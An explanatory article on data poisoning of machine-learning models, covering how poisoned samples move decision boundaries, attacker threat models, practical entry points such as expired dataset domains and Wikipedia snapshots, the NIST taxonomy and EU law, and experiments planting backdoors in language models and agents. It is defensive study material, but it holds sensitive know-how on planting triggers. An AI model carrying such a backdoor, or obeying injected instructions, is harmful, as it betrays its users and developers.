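# Detecting and visualising the effects of data poisoning on model predictions

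## How training data shapes a model's predictions

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to make the trained model produce the predictions an attacker wants. The attacker can do this without touching the model itself, by adding, altering or relabelling some of the examples that the developer then unknowingly uses to train it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and researchers have since poisoned malware detectors, image classifiers, language models and models of medical and financial records.

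Cina, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Security Against Data Poisoning*, describe a simple case in which a company's promotional emails start going to a customer's spam folder. A competitor has been flooding the customer with spam that mentions the company's name, and the customer's filter, which trains on incoming mail, has learned to associate the name with spam. Every message the competitor sent was spam, so checking the labels would reveal no errors.

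### Samples, labels and loss

A training sample is one example from which a model learns, such as an email or a photograph. In supervised learning, each sample comes with a label, which is the answer the model should give, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or "dog" or "parrot" for a photograph. A classifier is a model that chooses among a fixed set of such answers. Its parameters are numbers that determine which answer it gives for each input, and training adjusts them so that its answers match the labels as closely as possible.

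The loss measures the disagreement between the model's prediction and the label. For classifiers, it is commonly the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled answer. If a spam filter gives an email a 95% chance of being legitimate and the label is "legitimate", the loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. If the label is "spam", the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0.

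Training lowers the average loss in many small gradient steps. The gradient records, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases, and a gradient step moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction:

new parameters = old parameters − (learning rate × average gradient over the samples)

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. Each sample contributes one term to the average, and the formula does not account for where a sample came from or whether its label is true. A mislabelled sample can even change the parameters more than a correctly labelled one. In logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, a sample's effect on the parameters is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives to the sample's label. For the email above, that is 0.05 with the correct label and 0.95 with the wrong one, so the mislabelled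 copy has 19 times the effect at that step, in the opposite direction.

After thousands of training steps, the samples' contributions are all mixed into one set of parameters. No parameter belongs to any particular sample, so a developer can't identify the effect of a poisoned sample just by inspecting the finished model.

### How one sample moves a boundary

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more for each class. The decision boundary is the surface where its prediction switches from one class to another, and poisoning changes predictions by moving that surface. This is simple enough to show by hand with the nearest-mean classifier, which averages the training samples of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the closest average. The Stanford NLP Group's textbook calls this method Rocchio classification and describes the boundary between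 two classes as the set of points equally distant from the two averages.

In this example, every input is a single number. Class A has training samples at 1, 2 and 3, with mean 2; class B has samples at 7, 8 and 9, with mean 8. The boundary lies halfway between the means, at 5. An attacker wants to change the prediction for one input, the target, at 4.45. The target is 2.45 from A's mean and 3.55 from B's, so the clean model (trained without poison) assigns it to A.

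The attacker now adds one sample at 3 and labels it B. B's mean becomes (7 + 8 + 9 + 3) ÷ 4 = 6.75, and the boundary moves to (2 + 6.75) ÷ 2 = 4.375. The target is now 2.30 from B's mean and still 2.45 from A's, so the prediction switches to B.

| | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of class A | 2 | 2 |
| Mean of class B | 8 | 6.75 |
| Decision boundary | 5 | 4.375 |
| Prediction for the target at 4.45 | A | B |
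| Clean training samples classified correctly | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The poisoning rate, meaning the poisoned share of the training set, is one in seven here, or about 14%. That is very high, but the effect is narrow. Only inputs between 4.375 and 5 are classified differently, and all six clean samples lie outside that range. The poisoned model assigns even the poisoned sample to A, despite its label, because at 3 it is still much closer to A's mean. Deleting that sample and retraining would return the boundary to 5.

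When each input is a single number, the sample responsible is easy to see because it is labelled B but sits among the A samples. Real inputs have far more dimensions. Even a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a 784-dimensional space. A neural network draws its final boundary in a different space, after passing the image through a series of layers that each turn the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers. Such a list of internal activations is called a representation of the input. Training tends to bring inputs of the same class close together in the later layers, even when their pixels have little in common.

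Two images that look different to a person can therefore have similar representations in a model. Cina and colleagues describe an attack that adds faint noise to a photograph of a parrot until its representation nearly matches that of a particular dog. The photograph still looks like a parrot and is labelled "parrot", but a model fine-tuned on it may classify the dog as a parrot too. This is clean-label poisoning, in which every altered sample has a label that looks correct.

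Cina and colleagues also sketch how different attacks change a model's boundary between dogs and parrots. When the attacker swaps labels at random to make the model worse overall, the whole boundary tilts and errors appear everywhere. A targeted attack leaves nearly all of the boundary in place but opens a pocket around one dog, which the model then labels a parrot. A backdoor attack plants behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In their drawing the trigger is a yellow sticker, and any dog picture with the sticker ends up on the parrot side.

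### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Language models learn by the same procedure, although most of their data needs no human labelling. The developer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and trains the model to predict each token from those before it, using the actual next token as the label. This stage, called pretraining, uses mostly unvetted text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, far more than people could read.

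Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose. For instance, to turn a pretrained model into a chat assistant, developers usually start by training it on example conversations with ideal replies written by people. They may then collect human judgements of which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. An attacker who can contribute to the web text used in pretraining, the example replies or the judgements could poison the corresponding stage of training.

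Defenders face different problems in pretraining and fine-tuning. A fine-tuning set may be small enough to inspect, but each sample makes up a larger share of it. Pretraining data is too large to inspect closely, and it often isn't available, since many developers download and fine-tune a model that someone else has pretrained. The downloaded model carries any effects of poisoned pretraining data.

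### Other attacks that resemble poisoning

An attacker can also leave the training data alone and tamper with the inputs to a finished model, which researchers call evasion. An input modified so that the model gets it wrong is called an adversarial example. For instance, a sticker on a stop sign can make a classifier label it as some other sign. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, contrasts evasion, which leaves the model uncorrupted, with poisoning, which can have lasting effects on its behaviour.

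Prompt injection also targets a language model after training, without changing its parameters. The model receives its developer's instructions and outside material, such as a user's message or a web page, as one stream of text. An attacker hides instructions in the outside material, and the model may follow them. If the developer later trains a new model on a web page containing these instructions, they could act as poison.

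Backdoors are hard to classify because the attacker has to corrupt the training data and later present the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues class them as poisoning, while *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) excludes them because they involve manipulation at test time. One way to distinguish them from attacks that happen only at test time is to imagine giving the same input to the clean model. An adversarial example or an injected instruction might well succeed there too, but a trigger should do nothing because the clean model never learned to respond to it.

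### Why good accuracy does not rule out poisoning

Developers usually judge a classifier on test data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. Clean accuracy is the share of untampered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of targeted or triggered inputs for which the poisoned model gives the output the attacker wants. To measure it for a backdoor, the tester adds the trigger to test inputs and counts how many the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The tester leaves out inputs that already belong to that class, because the model would assign them to it even without a backdoor.

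Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured attack success rate and clean accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 images and tested them on 2,000. To plant a backdoor, they added a white square of three by three pixels to the corner of some training images and relabelled those images as zeros. The altered images replaced clean ones and made up 5, 10 or 20% of the training set. The attack success rate was between 98.6% and 100% in every case. Clean accuracy changed by at most 1.15 percentage points and sometimes rose. With 5% poisoning, for example, logistic regression's clean accuracy rose from 90.05% to 90.10%, while the attack success rate was 98.6%.

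This small study used a crude, visible trigger, a single random seed and a lot of poison, so it provides little evidence about how hard a careful attack would be to find. It does show that accuracy is the wrong test. The white square never occurs in the clean test images, so accuracy on those images doesn't measure how the model responds to it. An attack on one target can be even harder to notice. If the target is among 10,000 test inputs, switching its prediction lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, and if it isn't, accuracy may not change at all.

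Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning that aims at general damage usually detectable from standard performance metrics. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiments, giving 20% of the MNIST training images random wrong labels cut logistic regression's accuracy from 90.05% to 83.00%. But the random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, fell only from 94.75% to 94.00% under the same attack. Such drops are also harder to see in practice, because a developer who has unknowingly collected poisoned data lacks the clean model that Khan and Abusaqer had for comparison. With 2,000 test images, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so 89% and 90% would look equally normal.

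Attack success rates can also be misleading on their own. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) recommends plotting attack success and clean performance together against the poisoning rate, since an attack that needs a large share of the data, or that visibly damages the model, is less of a threat than its success rate alone suggests. Success rates for targeted attacks are usually averaged over randomly chosen targets. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* points out that this average hides how much targets differ in difficulty. A rate of 50% could mean that the attack succeeds half the time on every target, or that it always succeeds on half of the targets and never on the rest.

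### Scoring a detector

A tool that searches for poison is itself a classifier, with its own errors. The convention, which *Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators* (2025) also follows, is that "positive" means poisoned. Three measures then describe how well the tool works, and Google's machine-learning course defines them for classifiers in general:

- Recall is the share of poisoned samples that the detector flags.
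- The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags by mistake.
- Precision is the share of flagged samples that really are poisoned.

Precision depends heavily on how rare the poison is. In a dataset of 100,000 samples of which 100 are poisoned, a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 90 poisoned samples and 999 clean ones, so its precision is 90 ÷ 1,089, or about 8%. Someone checking the flagged samples by hand would go through roughly eleven clean samples for every poisoned one. Accuracy is also misleading here, because this detector classifies about 99.0% of the samples correctly, while one that never flags anything classifies about 99.9% correctly.

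Raising the threshold for a flag generally reduces false alarms but misses more poisoned samples. Another option is to delete every flagged sample, which in this example removes only 1% of the clean data but leaves ten poisoned samples. Whether ten are enough for the attack to succeed depends on the attack and the model; one was enough against the nearest-mean classifier. When the test is applied to finished models, "positive" means a poisoned model, and the same measures apply to a collection of poisoned and clean models.

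A developer with a dataset of uncertain origin and a model that scores well on its test therefore still needs to know which samples, if any, are poisoned, which predictions they have changed, and whether anyone can find out either before the model goes into use.

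## What an attacker can change, know and want

Researchers design a poisoning detector for a particular kind of attacker, and it may fail against others. They describe that attacker in a threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and how much poison the attacker can use.

### Goals

The crudest goal is to make the model worse at everything. Security researchers call this an availability attack, because a bad enough model is about as useful as one that is switched off. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who padded spam with long runs of words from legitimate email. A filter trained on these messages began to block legitimate email.

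A targeted attack changes the prediction for one or a few inputs, while a subpopulation attack changes predictions for a whole group, such as loan applicants in one occupation. The attacker picks the group by shared features or by closeness in representation space, and needs an amount of poisoned data proportional to the group's size. A developer might notice the damage by measuring accuracy separately for that group, but would first have to think of checking it.

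With a backdoor, the attacker doesn't need to choose the affected inputs in advance. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack on face recognition whose triggers were physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings, so anyone could activate the backdoor by putting them on.

An attacker can also use poisoning to make it easier to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Wang and Luan (2026) cite work showing this in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of attacks on data and models.

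### Knowledge

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the model's architecture and the training settings. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it so they can test a defence against the worst case, including an adaptive attacker who knows which defence is in use and designs the poison to evade it.

A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, though they may be able to send it inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge. They may know the architecture but not the parameters, or have data similar to the developer's. They can train a surrogate model as a stand-in for the victim's and craft poison that works on the surrogate, which may also work on the victim's model.

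### Capability and budget

The attacker may be able to insert new samples, alter existing ones or change their labels, but often can't do all three. Someone who uploads files to a malware-analysis service controls the files but not their labels, which antivirus software assigns. Vassilev and colleagues give this as a realistic setting for clean-label poisoning. A dishonest annotator controls only the labels.

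The budget limits how many samples the attacker can alter or add and how much each may change. Papers usually express the number of samples as a poisoning rate, but the attacker has to produce the samples themselves, and a small number of them is a tiny percentage of a very large dataset. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that about 250 documents could backdoor language models of quite different sizes.

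### The attack as a two-level optimisation problem

These choices fit into one mathematical statement. The attacker wants to

choose P from C to minimise A(θ\*(P)),

where θ\*(P) is the θ that minimises L(θ; D(P)).

The symbols mean the following:

- D is the clean training set, and P is the attacker's set of changes to it.
- D(P) is the training set after those changes.
- C is the collection of all changes the attacker could make, given their capability and budget.
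- θ stands for the model's parameters.
- L is the training loss, averaged over all the samples in D(P).
- θ\*(P) is the set of parameters that training produces from the poisoned data.
- A is the attacker's own loss, which is low when the poisoned model does what the attacker wants.

The first line is the attacker's outer problem. The second line is the inner problem, which the developer solves by training the model as usual. The attacker can influence θ only by choosing P, knowing that the developer will train on the resulting data.

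The attacker's goal determines A. For a single target input, A is the loss on that input, computed with the label the attacker wants. For a subpopulation, A is the average of that loss over the group. For a backdoor, A is the average over many inputs with the trigger added, and the attacker usually adds a term that keeps the loss on clean inputs low so that the model still passes its accuracy test. For an attack meant to degrade the whole model, A is the negative of the average loss on clean inputs, so minimising A makes that loss as large as possible.

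In the nearest-mean classifier with class means at 2 and 8, an attacker who can add one sample labelled B at position p moves the boundary to 4 + p/8. The target at 4.45 switches to B once the boundary falls below it, so any p below 3.6 works. If the developer rejects every B sample below 6, one sample at 6 moves the boundary only to 4.75, and the attack fails. With four samples at 6, the boundary moves to about 4.43 and the attack succeeds. The screening rule raises the number of poisoned samples the attacker needs from one to four, but it also pushes them closer to the genuine B samples, where they are harder to spot.

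For a neural network, the inner problem has no such formula. Every candidate P would need its own training run, and the result would still depend on random choices made during training. Attackers therefore approximate the effect of P or use a surrogate. Many backdoor attacks, like Khan and Abusaqer's white square, skip the optimisation.

Defenders can intervene at different points in this problem. Data screening shrinks C by ruling out some of the changes the attacker could make. Robust training methods replace the inner problem with one that is less sensitive to a few odd samples. A model audit changes neither and examines θ\*(P) for signs of A.

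### Points of entry

For years, most papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could get samples into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways for someone without inside access to get samples into the large datasets that developers collect from the web.

The first exploits datasets that consist of links. LAION-400M, for instance, is a list of about 400 million image addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from the original websites. Some of those sites' domain names have since expired, and whoever buys one can serve different images from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainers and the later user see different content at the same address. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images,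 for no more than $60 a year. New datasets can be vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000 in total.

To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They served no images, and tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images in that copy, or 0.00025% of the total, without changing any captions, and trained an image-and-text model on it. The model misclassified the chosen target in 60% of attempts. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time.

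The second way exploits datasets that copy a site at a known moment. Language-model developers generally train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but an edit made just before a snapshot can stay in the copy permanently. From the timing of past snapshots and reversions, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest 25.3%. The researchers didn't account for edit limits and account bans, and they don't expect anyone to reach these percentages, but known attacks require poisoning a far smaller share of the data. Six of the image datasets have since published hashes (digital fingerprints) of their images so that users can check what they download.

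Attackers can also poison systems that learn from their users, such as spam filters. Vassilev and colleagues describe a subtler case in factories and power plants, where operators retrain attack detectors on recent sensor readings because the equipment drifts over time. An attacker who inserts false data into these readings can teach the detector to accept it as normal, so that a later attack goes unnoticed.

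Fine-tuning data often comes from people the developer pays or recruits in large numbers. Vassilev and colleagues report that poisoned human feedback can plant a secret word that works as a universal jailbreak, meaning any request containing it gets past the model's safety training. Other attacks have made code assistants suggest insecure code. Contributors are supposed to shape the model's behaviour, so the developer can't treat their influence as suspicious in itself.

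A pretrained model can also be poisoned before anyone downloads it. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a research programme run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public datasets and pretrained models it uses. A backdoor in a downloaded model can survive both fine-tuning and further safety training. The supplier may also have planted it by editing the parameters directly, which Vassilev and colleagues class separately as model poisoning. In that case, the training data would contain no poisoned samples to find, even if the supplier shared it.

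### What the defender holds

A defender who holds the training data and can afford to retrain has the most options. They can screen the data before training, estimate the influence of each sample, or retrain without suspicious samples to see whether a prediction changes. Retraining is realistic for a spam filter or a small fine-tuning run, but the developer of a large language model may be unable to afford a second training run even if they hold all the pretraining data.

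Many organisations hold only the weights of a model that someone else trained. They can feed the model any input, read its internal activations and compute gradients, so they can search for a trigger. They can't trace a wrong prediction to a training sample because they don't have the training data. Reese and colleagues designed their TrojAI programme around this situation because buyers of models often know little or nothing about how the supplier trained them. The programme didn't cover methods for finding poisoned data in a corpus.

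A customer who reaches a model only through a web service can send inputs and read outputs. Some services also return probabilities, which show when a prediction is close to switching, but the customer cannot see activations or gradients to guide a search for a trigger. If the trigger is an unusual phrase, they may never try it.

A defender can be in more than one of these positions within a single project. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model has the fine-tuning data but only the weights from earlier training, so it may need to screen the data and audit the downloaded model. The defender's options also depend on having a small set of trusted samples, because many methods need one for comparison. Collecting that set from the same source as the suspect data could bring in the same poison.

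### Cases outside the laboratory

Public evidence of poisoning in the wild is thin, and most of it doesn't show what the poison did to a model.

Vassilev and colleagues list three incidents, all involving systems that kept learning after release. Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down in less than a day, after users had taught it to post abuse. The change in behaviour was public and obvious, but users could also get Tay to repeat their words on request, so not every offensive post is evidence of learning. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter to let other malicious mail through. Vassilev and colleagues report no measurement of whether the filter changed.

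The third incident involved VirusTotal, a service where security companies share suspicious files. Someone submitted many slightly different versions of one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks files for payment. According to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, several vendors then began labelling the files as that ransomware, although most of the files wouldn't run. Of the incidents, this comes closest to demonstrating an effect on working classifiers, but there was no comparison with the same classifiers trained on clean data.

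Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already used their domain attack, by searching for domains that had changed owner and now served different images. In a dataset of 3.3 million images they found one such domain, which belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but the search was difficult because about 175 million images there had changed since the dataset's release. Judging from a sample, they thought most of these changes were innocent. They inspected only a few thousand domains closely, so they could have missed a small attack.

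Some artists poison their own work openly. In January 2024, Shan, Zhao and colleagues at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free tool that makes faint changes to a picture. An image generator trained on the altered picture without permission learns the wrong association, such as drawing a cat when asked for a dog. In the team's experiments, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt one prompt in a version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, that the researchers had trained themselves. There seems to be no public evidence that pictures altered by artists have changed a commercial generator.

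Propaganda campaigns may be trying something similar with text. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, publishes huge numbers of articles that few people read, so some researchers suspect they are intended for language models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 and reported that they repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. A later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found disinformation in only 5% of answers, and attributed the references to Pravda sites mainly to a lack of better sources on obscure topics. Neither result establishes poisoning, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat an article it never trained on. Distinguishing poisoning from web search would require access to the training data or a model trained without those articles.

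### The NIST taxonomy and EU law

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is the US government's reference vocabulary for these attacks, although its use is voluntary. It sorts attacks first by the property they violate: availability, integrity (the model gives the output the attacker wants) or privacy. For generative models it adds misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions. Each class has an identifier, and the March 2025 edition gives these for poisoning of predictive models:

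| Class | NIST identifier | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | NISTAML.013 | Degrades the whole model through its training data |
| Clean-label poisoning | NISTAML.012 | Alters samples without control of their labels |
| Targeted poisoning | NISTAML.024 | Changes predictions for a few inputs or a subpopulation |
| Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023 | Plants a response to a trigger |
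| Clean-label backdoor | NISTAML.021 | Plants a trigger without control of the labels |
| Model poisoning | NISTAML.011, .026 and .051 | Changes the model's parameters directly |

NIST uses "data poisoning" both for one class of attack and, more broadly, for any attack through the training data.

Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, to make them resistant to outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on the training data, which it calls data poisoning, and on pretrained components, which it calls model poisoning.

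The article doesn't prescribe a method or specify how much poison a system must be able to detect. It leaves accuracy and robustness to be measured by benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, notes that Article 55 covers general-purpose models separately, and draws on machine-learning research to discuss how hard both articles may be to apply.

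The duty in Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

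## How poisoned samples change predictions, and how many it takes

Poisoning attacks differ in which predictions they change, what traces they leave for a detector to find and how much poisoned data they need. For some attacks, a roughly fixed number of poisoned samples seems to be enough, however large the dataset, while for others the poisoned share of the data matters more.

### Wrong labels

A wrong label moves the decision boundary near the mislabelled sample, as in the nearest-mean example. If the mislabelled samples have something in common, they should mostly change predictions for inputs that share it. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, tested this with language models that sort security alerts into malicious and benign. They took 1,000 correctly labelled synthetic alerts and added 100 malicious ones from a user called Alice,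 all labelled benign. After fine-tuning on this data, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B both classified every malicious test alert from Alice as benign. Models fine-tuned without the poison made the same mistake on 20% (Llama) and 71% (Qwen) of these alerts, so the poison explains only part of Qwen's failure.

The poisoning may also have affected predictions for users other than Alice. Both poisoned models scored 82.7% on the general validation set, compared with 96% and 86% for the clean ones. Qwen had scored 17.3% before any fine-tuning. That score and the poisoned models' 82.7% add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the original model called every alert malicious and the poisoned models called every alert benign. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how the poisoned models classified malicious alerts from other users, which would show whether the effect extended beyond Alice.

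Wrong labels are usually the easiest form of poisoning to detect. A mislabelled sample has a different label from similar samples, so a model trained on the rest of the data gives it a high loss, and a person who reads it can often see the error. The loss falls if mislabelled samples outnumber correct ones in some region of the data, because the model then learns the wrong label there.

### Clean-label samples

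Clean-label poisoned samples have correct labels, so checking labels doesn't reveal them. The parrot photograph in the earlier example has nearly the same representation as a particular dog, and its effect depends on how much of the model the developer retrains. If the developer retrains only the last layer, the boundary shifts around the dog. If the developer retrains earlier layers too, the dog's representation can also move towards the parrots, along with that of the poisoned photograph.

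The prediction changes for the target and perhaps for a few very similar inputs. Other dogs are still classified correctly because plenty of clean dog photographs surround them. The attack can be detected in the model's representations, where the poisoned samples lie unusually close to another class. They also tend to resemble one another, since the attacker built them all around one target. In *SAGE*'s experiments on three such attacks, two confirmed poisoned images were enough to find most of the others by similarity, provided the clean images used for comparison were balanced across classes. A defender would still need another way to find the first two.

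### Triggers as shortcuts

A backdoor trigger appears in every poisoned sample alongside the behaviour the attacker wants, so the model can lower its loss on all of them by learning one simple rule that links the two. If the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean data, almost nothing contradicts the rule. Predictions then change for inputs that contain the trigger and stay nearly the same for everything else. The poisoning leaves a pattern in the data that keeps appearing with the same label or response. It also makes the model react disproportionately to a small part of the input, which a tester sees only by presenting the trigger or something close to it.

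Poisoned samples share features besides the trigger, and the model has to learn which one matters. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can help the model learn this. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. They then fine-tuned a small network on these images together with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. When they added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified only 9.8% of them as 7. It could fit the poisoned images by learning to label the shapes of 0 to 4 as 7, without using the patch.

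Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 ruled out that explanation and raised the rate to 60.5%. Without the patch, the network classified at most 0.3% of the test digits as 7s. Adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, so extra data alone didn't strengthen the backdoor.

### Scattered samples

Poisoned data can also shift a model's general tendencies without a trigger or a single target input. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on short answers to ordinary instructions. Another model had written the answers after being instructed to favour a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, and the researchers had removed any answer that seemed to refer to that subject. They then asked the fine-tuned models to name their favourites. With Reagan as the subject, the attack succeeded 74% of the time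 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0% after training on clean answers.

This kind of poison can change any answer that touches on the subject, while unrelated answers stay much the same. Individual samples show little sign of poisoning, and none of the four main filters that Draganov and colleagues tried caught more than 6% of the poisoned ones. The changed opinion is easier to see in the finished model, because anyone who asks about the subject can observe it, though they would need to know how a clean model answers to recognise the change.

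### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

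The poison taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. An average loss of 3.0 gives a perplexity of about 20, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, which meant the text was visibly degraded.

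With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet the backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training, after similar numbers of poisoned documents.

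To test a different behaviour, the researchers resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. When they packed the poison into batches that contained nothing else, the attack took about four batches of 1,024 samples, far more than 250. Models needed more samples when the poison was concentrated, perhaps because they must take a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. The number of samples needed is therefore nearly constant across dataset sizes for a given attack and training method, but it can be quite different for another attack.

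The poisoned documents also have to reach the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated comments on web pages and estimated that an attempt to plant a comment on a random page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in a language model's training data. Most pages don't take comments, and filters remove many that do. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data.

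### Fine-tuning and fading

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 samples. The attack's success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned samples. Their fitted formula implies that an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, though they caution that other formulas could fit the data.

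The design of this experiment limits what it can show. The researchers always included as many correctly refused harmful requests as poisoned ones, so the larger datasets grew only by adding harmless requests, which don't teach the model when to refuse. Their experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo avoids this problem, because all the clean data consisted of English questions with English answers and the poison made the model answer in German. The attack reached 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. The number of poisoned samples needed varied from 20 to 90 across the learning rates tested.

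*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a comparable count from separate experiments. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) in a fine-tuning set of 24,500 produced the harmful behaviour on over 90% of triggered prompts and almost none of the others.

Backdoors weaken if training continues on clean data. In Pythia, the attack's success rate fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The model also stopped responding to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which would make the remaining backdoor harder to find by accident. In Llama, fine-tuning on about 100,000 clean samples reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

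Training against the planted behaviour worked much faster. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on German questions answered in English, 100 examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does might have no such examples.

### More complex behaviour

Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours that researchers can measure without further training. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned samples, and whether backdoors from pretraining survive the full process that turns a model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that Souly and colleagues' largest model was much smaller than today's leading ones, and that 250 poisoned documents may not be enough to teach a model to steal data.

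Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a backdoor with a harder behaviour, in which an agent runs an attacker's program when it meets the trigger. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. All the training after pretraining was clean. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, or about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as much as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

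With the more effective of two triggers, the attack succeeded on 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% of prompts, from the smallest model to the largest. With the other trigger, it succeeded on only 10.5% even in the largest model. These rates are higher than they would be for a single attempt, because a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. After pretraining, the poisoned models scored within one point of the clean ones on general benchmarks, and they almost never produced the command without the trigger.

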